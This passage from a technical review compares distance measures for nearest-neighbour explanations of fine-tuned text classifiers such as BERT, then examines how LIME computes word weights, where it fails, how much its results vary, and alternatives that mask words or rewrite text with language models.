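| Gradient cosine | 0.996 | 0.753 |

Every measure except the dot product passed the randomization test. On Vehicle, the dot product ranked the examples much the same with the untrained network as with the trained one, with a correlation of 0.85. Last-layer Euclidean distance and cosine passed less clearly than gradient cosine. Their correlations were 0.62 and 0.60 on Segment, while gradient cosine's stayed between −0.07 and 0.04 on every dataset. Hanawa and colleagues recommend gradient cosine.

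Despite its low average, the dot product scored higher than Euclidean distance on both text datasets in the class test with the Bi-LSTM, with 0.93 against 0.89 on TREC and 0.89 against 0.84 on AGNews. Its average is low because it did poorly on the small image networks and tabular data, scoring 0.20 on CIFAR-10 and 0.17 on Segment. Gradient cosine scored 1.00 on both text datasets.

The subclass results on text are weaker for every measure. On AGNews, Euclidean distance scored 0.53, cosine 0.54, the dot product 0.52 and gradient cosine 0.65. If the four topics split evenly into two pairs, a random example of the right class would match the input's topic about half the time. So after training on merged labels, the last layer's nearest neighbour was almost no better than a random example at matching the input's topic. Joining all the hidden layers raised cosine's average over all datasets from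 0.636 to 0.738, but that version failed the randomization test.

The choice of distance changed the explanation for one AGNews headline, which reported that a poll had found John Kerry's lead in California widening. The Bi-LSTM correctly labelled it "World". By both Euclidean distance and cosine, the nearest training example was a headline about a hurricane approaching the Bahamas and Florida, labelled "Sci/Tech". The dot product returned a "World" item about eurozone finance ministers and oil prices. Gradient cosine returned a Reuters poll on Bush and Kerry, the only one of the three examples that would satisfy most people as an explanation.

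The class and subclass tests check whether explanations will satisfy people. Hanawa and colleagues present both as minimal requirements for plausibility, arguing that people who are shown a dog as the reason for "cat" will start to ignore the model. A measure that never returned neighbours from another class would get a perfect score on the class test, but such a neighbour may accurately reflect how the model represents the input. In the worked example, B fails the class test if its label is class 2, even though it is the example that shows how near the input is to the boundary.

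The randomization test does concern faithfulness, but passing it is necessary, not sufficient. A program that used the trained weights only as a seed for shuffling the training set would pass, even though its neighbours would be meaningless. None of the networks tested were transformers, and the Bi-LSTMs had at most 27,000 parameters, compared with 110 million in the smaller BERT.

### Why long vectors spoil the dot product

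For a given input, ‖h‖ is fixed, so the dot product ranks training examples by ‖hᵢ‖ cos(h, hᵢ). A training example whose embedding has length 10 and a cosine of 0.2 with the input scores 2, which ranks it above one whose embedding has length 1.5 and points in the same direction as the input. A few very long vectors can therefore rank highest for inputs of all kinds. These are hubs like those described earlier, but here the dot product formula creates them.

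Hanawa and colleagues found this pattern in the gradient measures that use dot products, including influence functions. Examples with very long gradients were rare in CIFAR-10, but these measures selected almost no others, whatever the input's class. Replacing the dot product with cosine similarity largely fixed the problem on text. With the Bi-LSTM on TREC, the class test score for influence functions rose from 0.29 to 0.99.

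With transformer embeddings, the dot product fails an even simpler test, which is to retrieve a training text when that same text is the query. Pezeshkpour and colleagues fine-tuned BERT for sentiment and for NLI, and used every training text as a query. Euclidean distance and cosine similarity always ranked the text itself first. The dot product did so for only 0.73% of the sentiment texts and 1.3% of the NLI pairs, and ranked it in the top ten for only 2% and 6%. The self-retrieval check suggested earlier for catching an outdated index therefore doesn't work with the dot product.

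This failure doesn't require extreme vectors. Suppose the query's embedding has length 1, and another text of the same class has an embedding of length 1.01 and a cosine of 0.999 with the query. The dot product of the query with itself is 1, but with the other text it is 1.009. When all texts of a class point in nearly the same direction, a 1% difference in length is enough to decide the order. In the squared Euclidean distance, the difference in length contributes only 0.0001, while the difference in angle contributes 0.002. The small effect of length may also explain why Pezeshkpour and colleagues found that Euclidean distance and cosine retrieved largely the same examples from BERT.

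The dot product was also worse at exposing a shortcut. In the word-overlap comparison described earlier, the rate was 0.56 for neighbours chosen by either cosine or Euclidean distance, and 0.44 for the dot product, close to random selection. But the dot product had the lowest correlation with an untrained model of any similarity measure, at 0.005 on sentiment and −0.002 on NLI. With BERT, it therefore did best on the randomization test, even though it failed to match most training texts to themselves.

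### What gradient cosine gains from the label

For a linear head without constants, Hanawa and colleagues show that gradient cosine splits into two factors. Let p be the vector of predicted probabilities and e the vector with a 1 for the label and 0 elsewhere. Their difference r = p − e is called the residual, and the gradient with respect to W consists of every product of an entry of r with an entry of h. It follows that

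cos(g, gᵢ) = cos(r, rᵢ) · cos(h, hᵢ)

The second factor is the ordinary cosine between embeddings. The first, cos(r, rᵢ), depends on the labels. A residual is negative at the label's position and positive elsewhere, so cos(r, rᵢ) is never negative for two examples with the same label but often is for two with different labels.

The sleeping man example shows how strong this effect is. The classifier gives it probabilities of 0.786 for contradiction, 0.175 for neutral and 0.039 for entailment. Using the predicted label, contradiction, the residual is (−0.214, 0.175, 0.039). A training pair with exactly the same embedding must get the same probabilities. If annotators labelled that pair contradiction, its gradient cosine with the input is 1. If they labelled it neutral, its residual is (0.786, −0.825, 0.039) and the gradient cosine is −0.98. The pair would rank first with one label and near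 the very bottom with the other, even though its embedding is the same in both cases.

Gradient cosine's score of 0.996 on the class test is less remarkable because the test checks for an example with the predicted label, and the measure already contains that label. In practice, gradient cosine works much like a filter that hides neighbours with other labels, and it has the same drawback. Its subclass score of 0.753 is better evidence, because all examples in a merged class have the same label. Hanawa and colleagues found that the residual factor alone did no better than chance on the subclass test, so the rest of the gradient must have contributed.

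In the worked example, if B has the label class 2, both factors in the formula are −1, so B gets the highest possible gradient cosine, 1, although its embedding points the opposite way. This makes sense for training, because teaching the head that the opposite vector belongs to the opposite class moves W in the same direction. Including the gradient for the constants b lowers B's value to −0.55 and puts C first with 0.89. Leaving out b can therefore change which examples a program retrieves.

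Gradient cosine also takes a lot of storage for a whole transformer. With 110 million weights at 4 bytes each, storing one gradient for each of the 550,152 SNLI training pairs would take about 240 terabytes. Using only the head's gradient avoids this, because the program can compute it from the stored embeddings, probabilities and labels. But the similarity is then the embedding cosine multiplied by a label factor. Showing the embedding cosine and the label separately makes the reason for each example's rank much clearer.

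### Dimensions that dominate the distance

The cosine is a sum with one term per dimension, hₘhᵢₘ / (‖h‖‖hᵢ‖). Timkey and van Schijndel measured how much each dimension contributes to this sum for random pairs of tokens. In layers 10 and 11 of XLNet, a transformer similar in size to BERT, a single dimension contributed more than 99% of the average cosine. In the last layer, the corresponding dimension had a mean of 180, while the others averaged about zero with a standard deviation of 0.77.

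A large mean and a large variance cause different problems. A dimension with a large mean and little variance pushes all cosines towards 1, as in the example of (10, 1) and (10, −1), but its mean doesn't affect Euclidean distance. A dimension with a large variance determines which texts count as close under either measure. Subtracting the mean solves only the first problem, and Timkey and van Schijndel found that it helped little in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three dimensions also had exceptionally high variance. In RoBERTa's last layer, cosines computed without one of the dimensions explained 57% of the variance in the original cosines, and those computed without three explained 30%.

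They also set individual dimensions to zero and measured how much the model's word predictions changed. The dimensions that dominated the cosine were not the ones that mattered most to the predictions. The mismatch was mild in BERT's final layer and severe in GPT-2 and XLNet. Standardising brought the most consistent improvement of the remedies they tried, which included removing the main directions of variation and replacing values with ranks. But they judged improvement by how well the cosines matched people's ratings of word similarity, so this result doesn't show that neighbours found with standardised embeddings explain a classifier better.

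It may even make them worse in a fine-tuned classifier whose large dimensions help to separate the classes. Rudman and colleagues don't know why this happens in some models but not in others, but anyone with a linear head can check their own model. For dimension m, with standard deviation σₘ over the training set, the quantity

σₘ · |wⱼₘ − wₖₘ|

is the change in the score difference between classes j and k when that dimension moves by one standard deviation. If a dominant dimension has a high value, the classifier relies on it, and standardising will reduce its share of the distance. If the value is near zero, standardising removes a distraction.

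Standardising changes the order more for some models than for others. *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (2024) compared cosines for noun compounds before and after standardising. The rank correlations were between 0.86 and 0.96 for BERT across two English and two Portuguese sets of sentences, but 0.65 for LLaMA2 on one of the English sets. Even with a correlation of 0.96, the examples shown to a reader may change, because a correlation over the whole list depends mostly on the middle of the ranking and the reader sees only the first few examples.

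### The scale of a dimension can be arbitrary

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, describe a deeper problem, which is that cosine similarity can depend on an arbitrary scaling of the embedding dimensions. They studied recommender models that predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of two learned vectors. Doubling a dimension in every user vector and halving it in every item vector leaves all the predictions unchanged but changes the cosines between items. Under one common form of training, any such rescaling is an equally good solution. When the vectors had as many dimensions as there were items, Steck and colleagues could choose a rescaling that made the cosine between any two different items zero.

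They also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known clusters. Three reasonable rescalings of the same trained model gave very different results for which items were alike. Another form of training penalises the size of the two sets of vectors separately and has a unique solution, but they leave open whether its cosines are the best ones.

Their proofs cover only linear models, though they expect deep networks to have similar problems. Part of the argument applies directly to BERT. The last operation before h multiplies each dimension by a learned number and adds another. Multiplying both numbers by ten for some dimension and dividing the matching weights of the next layer by ten would change the distances between embeddings but leave every prediction the same. In the worked example, multiplying the second coordinate by 0.1 changes no output, but it moves A to (1, 0.3), which is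 0.3 from the input, so A replaces B as the nearest example by Euclidean distance.

Perhaps the best argument for standardising is that it removes this particular ambiguity, since dividing by the standard deviation cancels any rescaling of a dimension. Rescaling doesn't affect distance along the head's directions either, because that distance depends only on the scores. The problem doesn't arise in this form for the vector u, because tanh keeps every dimension between −1 and 1, so the network cannot rescale its output freely.

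Bouhsine defends cosine similarity against Steck and colleagues' criticism, arguing that the problem is how the embeddings are trained. If training forces all embeddings to have length 1, they can't be arbitrarily rescaled, because that would break the constraint. But Bouhsine concedes that dividing the vectors by their lengths after ordinary training doesn't help, since the arbitrary scales have already affected the angles. A standard fine-tuned classifier is trained without this constraint, so neither its cosines nor its Euclidean distances are guaranteed to reflect similarity of meaning.

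### Collapse towards class means

The last layer's embeddings may also vary too little for any distance to be useful. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) summarises neural collapse, which can appear when training continues after a network already classifies its training data correctly. The embeddings of each class contract towards their mean, and the class means move to equal distances and equal angles from one another. The head's weight vectors line up with these means, until the classifier in effect chooses the class whose mean is nearest.

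With three classes, the class means would form an equilateral triangle. The plane of that triangle contains the two directions that affect the output, so distance between classes and distance along the head would be nearly the same. Within a class, only tiny differences would determine the order of the neighbours.

A standard measure of collapse compares the scatter within classes to the scatter between them:

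NC₁ = (1/C) · tr(Σ_W Σ_B⁺)

Here Σ_W is the covariance of embeddings around their own class mean, Σ_B is the covariance of the class means around their overall mean, tr is the sum of the diagonal entries, and the plus sign marks the pseudoinverse, which exists even when Σ_B is not invertible. Full collapse means NC₁ goes to zero.

*Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (2025) gives theoretical reasons to expect collapse in transformers. But fine-tuning usually stops after a few passes through the data, long before a network reaches an optimum. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) looked for collapse in BERT fine-tuned on MultiNLI, an NLI dataset spanning several genres, and on CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled for toxicity. NC₁ fell during the first few passes and then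 stayed roughly constant, even when they trained for more than three times the usual number of steps. Its values on training and unseen data were within a factor of ten of each other.

This is the most direct evidence on fine-tuned BERT, but it may not settle the question for the CLS vector. The feature vectors for MultiNLI had 98,304 entries (128 × 768), so Hill and colleagues apparently measured all token positions together. The CLS vector could be much more collapsed than the rest, since it is the one the head uses. One reason to expect less collapse in NLI than in image classification is label noise. *Linguistic Collapse* lists balanced classes and noise-free labels among the conditions for collapse, and SNLI's classes are balanced, but its annotators often disagree.

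Even a collapsed layer can retain useful detail. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs, such as airplane with dog, and trained an image network on the five labels until its embeddings collapsed into five clusters. Each cluster consisted of two smaller ones that matched the original classes and were still visible after 1,000 passes through the data. They clustered the embeddings without labels and trained a linear classifier on the result, which recovered the ten classes with 93% accuracy on test images.

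Hanawa and colleagues' subclass test on CIFAR-10 is less encouraging. Each merged class contained about five original classes, and the nearest neighbour by last-layer Euclidean distance came from the correct original class only 35% of the time in the small network and 29% in MobileNetV2, not far above the 20% expected by chance. The two results came from different networks and training, and finding clusters among thousands of points is easier than getting a single nearest neighbour right. The CIFAR-10 result is closer to the situation of someone who shows four examples.

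Anyone with an index can measure how collapsed their layer is by comparing the average squared distance between two random examples of the same class with the average between two of different classes. If the first is a tiny fraction of the second, the neighbours' labels are still informative, but their order within a class deserves little trust, and an earlier layer is worth trying.

### Checking how much the choice matters

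Since no measure is clearly right, it helps to know how often the choice would change what users see. Take a few hundred validation inputs, retrieve the k nearest training examples for each under two distances, and compute

overlap = (number of examples in both lists) / k

The next step is to average the overlap over the inputs. The value of k should equal the number of examples displayed, because two lists of fifty can agree well even when their first four entries differ. Random lists from a training set the size of SNLI's would have almost no overlap, so even an average of 0.25 means that the two distances agree more than chance would produce. It also means that, on average, three of the four examples displayed depend on the choice of distance.

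In the worked example with k = 2, Euclidean distance returns B and C, the cosine returns C and D, and the dot product returns D and C. The overlap is 0.5 between Euclidean distance and the cosine, and 1 between the cosine and the dot product, although those two rank C and D in opposite orders. Distance along the head's direction returns A and B, which has no overlap with the cosine's results.

Useful comparisons are Euclidean distance with and without standardising, Euclidean distance against cosine, and the full embedding against the head's directions. Near-duplicates can make the overlap look too low, since two lists may contain different hypotheses written for the same photograph. Counting two examples as a match when they have the same premise corrects for this. A useful baseline is the overlap, under a single distance, between the lists from this classifier and those from one fine-tuned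 with another random seed. If a new seed changes more of the examples than a new distance does, the choice of distance is the smaller problem.

If the overlap is high, the choice hardly matters, and standardised Euclidean distance is a good default. If the overlap is low, the next step is to check the distances for some of the affected inputs. When the fourth neighbour is at 410 and the fortieth at 415, dozens of examples are practically tied, and showing a representative sample of them is less misleading than showing the top four. When the gaps are large and the lists still differ, the two distances measure different kinds of similarity, and the labels in the two lists are worth comparing. If one list is all contradictions and the other is mostly neutral, the reader should see both.

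## Highlighting words with LIME

Nearest neighbours show which training texts the model represents similarly to the input, but they don't show which words of the input matter. LIME estimates each word's effect on the prediction. It needs only a function that takes a text and returns class probabilities, not the training data or the embeddings.

### The algorithm step by step

LIME accepts a single string, so to explain the sleeping-man pair, the user joins the premise and hypothesis with a separator such as "|||" and writes a function that splits them again before calling the classifier. LIME finds words by splitting the string at punctuation and spaces, so it never deletes a separator made of punctuation. The pair has 17 words, 16 of them distinct, because "man" occurs in both sentences and LIME counts "A" and "a" as different words.

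Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe the procedure for a text with d distinct words:

1. Draw a number s between 1 and d, each with equal probability.
2. Pick s of the distinct words at random and remove every occurrence of each. Record the result as a list z with a 1 for every word still present and a 0 for every word removed.
3. Run the altered copy through the classifier and save the probability y of the class to be explained.
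4. Give the copy a weight π, which is larger the fewer words it has lost.
5. Repeat this until there are enough samples, by default 5,000.
6. Fit a linear model that predicts y from z, and colour each word by its weight in that model.

If s is 3 and the words drawn are "man", "of" and "sleeping", the classifier receives "A inspects the uniform a figure in some East Asian country" as the premise and "The is" as the hypothesis.

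The weight in step 4 comes from the cosine between z and a list of ones, which stands for the complete text. After s removals this cosine is √(1 − s/d), and the weight is

π = exp(−(1 − √(1 − s/d))² / (2ν²))

where ν is the kernel width, 0.25 by default. The software multiplies the distances by 100, so its setting reads 25. For a text of ten distinct words, removing one word gives a weight of 0.98, removing five gives 0.50 and removing nine gives 0.02. Only the number of removed words counts, so a copy without "the" is as close to the original as a copy without "sleeping".

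This neighbourhood is wider than the word "local" suggests. Every value of s is equally common, and in a ten-word text, the copies missing three or more words hold 58% of the total weight. A LIME weight therefore mostly describes a word's effect in texts with many words missing.

In step 6, LIME chooses the intercept β₀ and the word weights β that minimise

Σᵢ πᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − β·zᵢ)² + λ‖β‖²

The sum runs over the samples, and errors on copies close to the original count more. The second term makes this a ridge regression, which keeps the weights from growing too large. Mardaoui and Garreau consider this term's effect negligible at the default λ = 1, because 5,000 samples far outnumber the few dozen words in a typical text.

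By default, a LIME explanation contains at most ten words, according to the documentation. Ribeiro and colleagues introduced such a limit because nobody can take in hundreds of weights, but it can also change the weights that remain. LIME removes few words from some copies of the text and many from others, so words tend to be present or absent together. In a long text with a very wide kernel, any two words are both present in a third of the copies, compared with a quarter if words were removed independently. When the surrogate leaves out a word, the weights of the remaining words therefore include part of its effect. It is safer to fit all the words and shorten the list afterwards.

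The other default is that LIME explains class 1, whatever the classifier predicts, so the user has to request the predicted class. If the NLI classes are numbered entailment 0, neutral 1 and contradiction 2, LIME will explain why the sleeping-man example is or isn't neutral. "Sleeping" would probably get a negative weight, and a reader who thought the colours were about contradiction would wrongly conclude that the word counted against it.

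### When a linear surrogate misleads

Consider a sentiment classifier and the text "not good". There are only four possible versions of this text, so one can fit the surrogate exactly. With equal weights for the four versions, the result is:

| Text | Positive score from the classifier | Positive score from the surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| not good | 0.1 | 0.275 |
| good | 0.9 | 0.725 |
| not | 0.4 | 0.225 |
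| (empty) | 0.5 | 0.675 |

The surrogate has an intercept of 0.675 and weights of −0.45 for "not" and 0.05 for "good". The highlighting would show "not" in a strong negative colour and leave "good" almost blank, as if "good" hardly affected the classifier's output.

"Good" strongly affects the score, raising it by 0.4 on its own (from 0.5 to 0.9) and lowering it by 0.3 after "not" (from 0.4 to 0.1). Its weight of 0.05 is the average of these two effects. As with "inspects" and "sleeping" earlier, a single weight cannot express an effect that depends on another word. More samples would not help, because the surrogate already has every version of the text.

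The surrogate's imperfect fit gives some warning that its explanation may be unreliable. Its R², the share of the variance in the classifier's scores that it reproduces, is 0.63, and it predicts 0.275 for the original text, while the classifier gives 0.1. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that there may be no faithful linear explanation if a classifier is highly non-linear even close to the input, and suggested showing users an estimate of the fit. LIME's software returns both the R² and the surrogate's prediction for the original text, but many displays omit them.

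A user who suspects such an interaction can give LIME a custom splitting function that treats "not good" as one unit. It is often simpler to print the classifier's scores for the four versions, which take less space than a paragraph explaining the weights.

LIME cannot explain some behaviour, however well the surrogate fits. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that calls sepia-toned pictures "retro", which the presence or absence of image patches cannot explain. Word order poses a similar problem for text. LIME never turns "the man follows the woman" into "the woman follows the man", so it cannot show whether the classifier distinguishes them.

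### What LIME provably recovers

Mardaoui and Garreau asked whether LIME produces sensible explanations for models so simple that the right answer is known. They proved that LIME's weights settle around fixed values as the number of samples grows, and they derived a formula for those values. One consequence is that if a model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, its LIME weights are the sums of theirs. Someone who averages the outputs of five fine-tuned classifiers can therefore explain the combined model by averaging their LIME weights.

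Additivity also relates a classifier's LIME weights for different classes. The class probabilities sum to 1, and a constant output gives every word a weight of zero. So if LIME uses the same samples for all classes and keeps all words, each word's weights across the classes sum to zero. With two classes, the weights for one are the negatives of the weights for the other.

For decision trees that test whether words are present, LIME recovers the words that the tree uses. If the model outputs 1 when a given word is present and 0 otherwise, that word gets a weight of 1 and all others get 0. A model that requires several words at once is harder to summarise. In the limit of a long text and a wide kernel, the formula of Mardaoui and Garreau gives each required word a weight that exceeds those of irrelevant words by

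6 / ((p + 1)(p + 2))

where p is the number of required words. This is 0.5 for each of two words and 0.3 for each of three, although removing any one of them would take the output from 1 to 0. The sizes of LIME's weights are therefore hard to compare across texts. A word with a weight of 0.3 could be a minor influence or one of three words that the decision cannot do without.

Their own example is a decision tree that outputs 1 if "food" is present, or if both "about" and "everything" are. The same formula gives "food" a weight of about 0.7 and the other two words about 0.2 each. In 100 runs with default settings on a Yelp review of 35 distinct words, LIME gave these three words high weights and the rest weights near zero, as predicted.

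Some linear models score a text by the TF-IDF values of its words, which are high for words that are frequent in the text but rare elsewhere. In these models, a word's LIME weight is about 1.36 times the product of its coefficient and its TF-IDF value. LIME therefore ranks the words correctly, apart from small errors that shrink as the text gets longer. The derivation assumes a very wide kernel, but experiments with the default width closely matched its results.

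These results are good, but they cover models that people can understand without LIME. They show that the procedure isn't broken in principle, and they are useful for testing an installation. For example, a toy classifier that outputs 1 whenever "food" is present should produce a weight close to 1 for "food". But a transformer is neither a small tree nor a linear model, and Mardaoui and Garreau left more complex models to future work.

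### How much the weights vary

LIME samples at random, so two runs on the same text give different weights. Mardaoui and Garreau proved how many samples are enough to bring all the weights within a distance ε of their final values, with a probability of at least 1 − η. If the model's output is at most 1, the number grows in proportion to

d⁹ · e^(10/ν²) · log(8d/η) / ε²

Doubling the number of distinct words multiplies the first factor by 512. With the default width, the second factor is e¹⁶⁰, a number with 70 digits. The bound is sufficient but far from necessary, as the experiments with 5,000 samples show. It is too large to use as a sample size, but it indicates that long texts and narrow kernels are the difficult cases.

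*Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) examined this instability on BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. It compared explanations from 1,000 to 7,000 samples with those from the default 5,000, using three sets of texts of different lengths. Too few samples make the surrogate unreliable, but each additional sample requires another call to the classifier. The paper treats the remaining instability as a security problem because an attacker may be able to exploit it.

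The simplest check is to run LIME ten times with different random seeds and report each word's average weight and standard deviation. If "inspects" has an average weight of 0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.07, the display shouldn't colour it. Four times as many samples roughly halves the standard deviation. Fixing the seed makes the explanation reproducible but no more accurate, because every run repeats the same random error.

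A better solution for short texts is to run every copy with at least one word removed through the classifier. A text with twelve distinct words has 4,095 such copies, fewer than LIME's 5,000 samples. One then multiplies each copy's kernel weight by the probability of drawing it, 1/(d × C(d, s)), where d is the number of distinct words and s is the number removed. This gives the values that LIME's sampling would approach as the number of samples grew, without random variation.

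LIME's word weights vary with the kernel width as well as the random seed. The user has to choose the width, and Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to do so. In one of their examples, the word "came" had a negative weight at a width of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. The default of 0.25 isn't far from the point where the sign changes, and rerunning LIME with new seeds at that width would not reveal the problem.

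This can happen with the text "not good". If its four versions have equal weights, as they would with an extremely wide kernel, "good" gets 0.05. If each version still appears once but is weighted by the default kernel, the full text has weight 1, each single word 0.50 and the empty text 0.0003. The empty text then has almost no effect on the surrogate, and "good" gets −0.30, its effect after "not". Both numbers are correct, but the first summarizes all four versions and the second summarizes the three closest to the input. Running LIME at half and at twice the default width shows which words' scores depend on the kernel width.

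Similar inputs can also get different explanations. In *Transparent Neighborhood Approximation for Text Classifier Explanation by Probability-Based Editing*, Cai, Ntoutsi and colleagues (2024) built 200 sets of five short restaurant reviews, with each set using the same adjective and noun in slightly different sentences. The outputs of the LSTM network they explained varied by only 0.005 on average within a set, but LIME's weight for the adjective, which averaged 0.441, varied by 0.109. A difference of 0.1 in a word's weight is therefore weak evidence that the classifier treats two texts differently.

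### Checking the fit, the units and the display

Cai and colleagues also measured how well LIME's surrogate fits a fine-tuned BERT. The average R² was 0.69 on Amazon reviews and 0.51 on Yelp reviews, with standard deviations of 0.20 and 0.28. On Yelp, the highlights did not account for about half of the variation in BERT's output on average, and much more for some reviews. The surrogate fit the LSTM better, with averages of 0.88 and 0.76. Because R² varies between texts, each explanation should come with the R² for its own text. A high R² shows only that the surrogate imitates the classifier on copies of the text with words removed, and it may not do so on real text.

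LIME's word weights also depend on the scale of the output being explained. The standard software explains probabilities, but Interpreto, another explanation library, explains raw scores by default and makes only 100 perturbations. For a two-class model, a drop in probability from 0.99 to 0.95 lowers the difference between the two scores by 1.65, while a drop from 0.60 to 0.56 lowers it by only 0.16. On confident predictions, the same word can therefore look minor in probabilities and decisive in raw scores, so two LIME tools may disagree without either having an error.

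Contractions are another source of confusion. Standard LIME removes whole words, but it splits text at punctuation, so "isn't" becomes "isn" and "t". LIME then attributes part of the negation's effect to "t", which it also removes from "can't" and "don't" elsewhere in the text. A custom splitting function that keeps contractions whole fixes this.

Other tools work on the pieces that the transformer's tokenizer produces. ferret, a library for comparing explanation methods, passes token IDs to LIME, which then assigns weights to parts of words. If a tokenizer splits "unhappy" into "un" and "happy", a reader may see a word that is half red and half green. Adding the two weights gives the surrogate's estimate of the effect of removing the whole word. Averaging them would make words with many pieces look less important than they are. Removing all the pieces of a word together is better still,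 because a copy of the text that keeps "happy" but drops "un" has a different meaning, and its score affects the weights of all the other words.

Even carefully computed weights can mislead readers if they are displayed badly. If the strongest word in each text sets the colour scale, a text in which no word matters looks as vivid as one in which a single word decides the classification. Printing each word's weight next to its colour prevents this confusion. If the display shows only ten words, readers also need to know that a word may be uncoloured only because of that limit.

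LIME's default plots can make words unreadable in languages written from right to left. Zia and Malik (2026), in *When Explanations Cannot Be Read*, tested plots from LIME and SHAP, another word-scoring method, in Arabic, Persian, Hebrew and Urdu. The default plots put letters in the wrong order and separated letters that should join. Zia and Malik drew 200 words per language as plot labels and had a text-recognition program read them back. The program's character error rate ranged from 82.0% for Arabic to 97.9% for Urdu. The weights were unaffected, so no numerical check would have caught the fault.

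A common workaround reshapes and reorders the letters before plotting. It reduced the error to about 0.01 for Arabic and Persian, but the error for Urdu rose slightly, to 0.998, because the Urdu font lacks the characters that the workaround substitutes. Version 3.11.0 of the plotting library Matplotlib, released in June 2026, fixes the default plots for Arabic and Persian. With this version, however, the old workaround scrambles text in all four languages without an error message. For these languages, a fluent reader should check a plot after every software update.

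### Text that nobody would write

Most of LIME's samples are not sentences. A copy of the sleeping-man pair may have "A man inspects of East country" as its premise and "man is" as its hypothesis. The classifier still returns probabilities for this copy, but its training data contained nothing similar, so training did not constrain its output on such fragments.

In *Explaining text classifiers through progressive neighborhood approximation with realistic samples*, Cai, Ntoutsi and colleagues (2023) give three objections to dropping words. First, words depend on one another through grammar and meaning, so removing them at random leaves incomplete texts. Second, these texts differ from those the classifier normally handles, so its behaviour on them may not be representative. Third, a short text yields too few different copies to fit a surrogate.

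The text "not good" illustrates the last objection. Half of LIME's 5,000 samples would be the empty text, with almost no weight. About 1,250 would be "not" and another 1,250 "good". The full text enters only once, as the starting point, so the prediction the user wanted to understand hardly affects the explanation. The surrogate then fits the single words almost perfectly and gives "not good" a positive score above 0.5, while the classifier gives it 0.1.

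The scores of meaningless fragments can also change the weights of real words. Suppose the classifier had given the empty text 0.8 instead of 0.5, with everything else the same. Users would not notice, because nobody submits an empty review. But if the four versions counted equally, the weight of "good" would go from 0.05 to −0.10 and that of "not" from −0.45 to −0.60. The default kernel gives almost no weight to the empty text, which protects against this particular case, but it gives substantial weight to texts that have lost a third of their words.

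The classifier's output on a fragment is still evidence of how the classifier behaves. If a hypothesis containing only "sleeping" gets a high probability of contradiction, the word has an effect of its own. LIME therefore works well for finding shortcuts, which by definition don't need the rest of the sentence. It is less reliable when a word's effect depends on the surrounding text. A low weight for "inspects" may mean that the classifier ignores the word, or only that it needs an intact premise to use it.

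### Masking and rewriting

LIME can replace a word with a placeholder instead of deleting it. The documentation recommends this setting if the classifier uses word order, which every transformer does, but LIME deletes words by default. DIANNA's *lime_text*, a wrapper around LIME, uses placeholders by default, so the two can give different weights for the same text.

Masking is particularly useful for NLI because it gives each occurrence of a word its own weight. If "man" appears in both the premise and the hypothesis, deletion removes it from both at once, so it cannot show how the prediction changes when only one sentence contains the word. Masking also keeps the other words in their positions.

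LIME's default placeholder is the string UNKWORDZ, which BERT's tokenizer breaks into several meaningless pieces. BERT's own mask token is a better placeholder because it appeared in pretraining, when the model learned to fill in hidden words. But it made up only a small part of each pretraining text and is usually absent from fine-tuning, so a sentence with half its words masked is still unlike the text BERT was trained on.

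Rewriting fills the gap with other words so that every copy is a normal sentence. The three methods compare the word with different things:

| Method | A copy without "sleeping" | What the weight compares |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The man is | "sleeping" against nothing |
| Masking | The man is UNKWORDZ | "sleeping" against an unknown word |
| Rewriting | The man is working | "sleeping" against the chosen replacement |

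With rewriting, a word's weight depends on what replaces it. "The man is working" fits someone inspecting a uniform, so the probability of contradiction should fall and "sleeping" should get a high weight. "The man is swimming" contradicts the premise just as "sleeping" does. If most replacements also contradict the premise, "sleeping" gets a weight near zero even though the decision depends on it.

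*LLiMe* (Angiulli, De Luca and colleagues, 2025) uses a large language model to write the neighbouring sentences. These may contain words that are not in the input, and the procedure ensures that they cover all the classes. Standard LIME doesn't guarantee this, and if every fragment of a text gets the same class, the surrogate has little to learn from. LLiMe also returns the edits that would most change the prediction, which many people will find easier to understand than a list of weights.

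Free rewriting makes it harder to attribute a change in the classifier's output to one word. If a paraphrase replaces "sleeping", changes the tense and shortens the sentence, any of the three could have changed the output. In *LIME-LLM*, Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this by choosing which words to keep. The language model must copy those words exactly and fill only the gaps. It writes one text for each pattern of gaps, with 20 texts per explanation, compared with LIME's 5,000 samples. Half are meant to preserve the predicted class and the rest to change it. The prompt forbids synonyms for important words, because a model asked to replace "terrible" might otherwise choose "poor". LIME-LLM then fits a linear surrogate, weighting each text by the average of its word overlap with the original and the similarity of their sentence embeddings.

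Cai and colleagues objected in 2024 that using neural text generators in explanations means explaining one black box with another, and this applies to both methods. Their alternative starts from real reviews of the opposite class and inserts words from the input where counts from 20,000 reviews make them likely. Every step can be inspected, and the surrogate's R² for BERT was 0.83 on Amazon and 0.78 on Yelp, higher than LIME's. However, each method measures R² on its own samples, so these numbers don't show which one describes the classifier better. Their method also produces some unnatural samples, such as "were the very bland: desserts" as a neighbour of "the desserts were very bland".

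### What LIME-LLM's scores measure

Mihaila and colleagues tested the methods on BERT classifiers for three tasks: sentiment in film reviews (SST-2), hateful and offensive posts (HateXplain), and grammatical acceptability (CoLA). They used 50 texts from each and compared the word weights with the words that human annotators had marked as reasons for the label. The score is the ROC-AUC, the probability that a marked word gets a higher weight than an unmarked one. Random weights would score 0.5.

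| Method | SST-2 | HateXplain | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

Partition SHAP also removes words, but averages each word's effect over many combinations of the other words. Integrated gradients uses the classifier's internal gradients. Mihaila and colleagues report that LIME-LLM improves on LIME by 34% on SST-2, 87% on HateXplain and 135% on CoLA.

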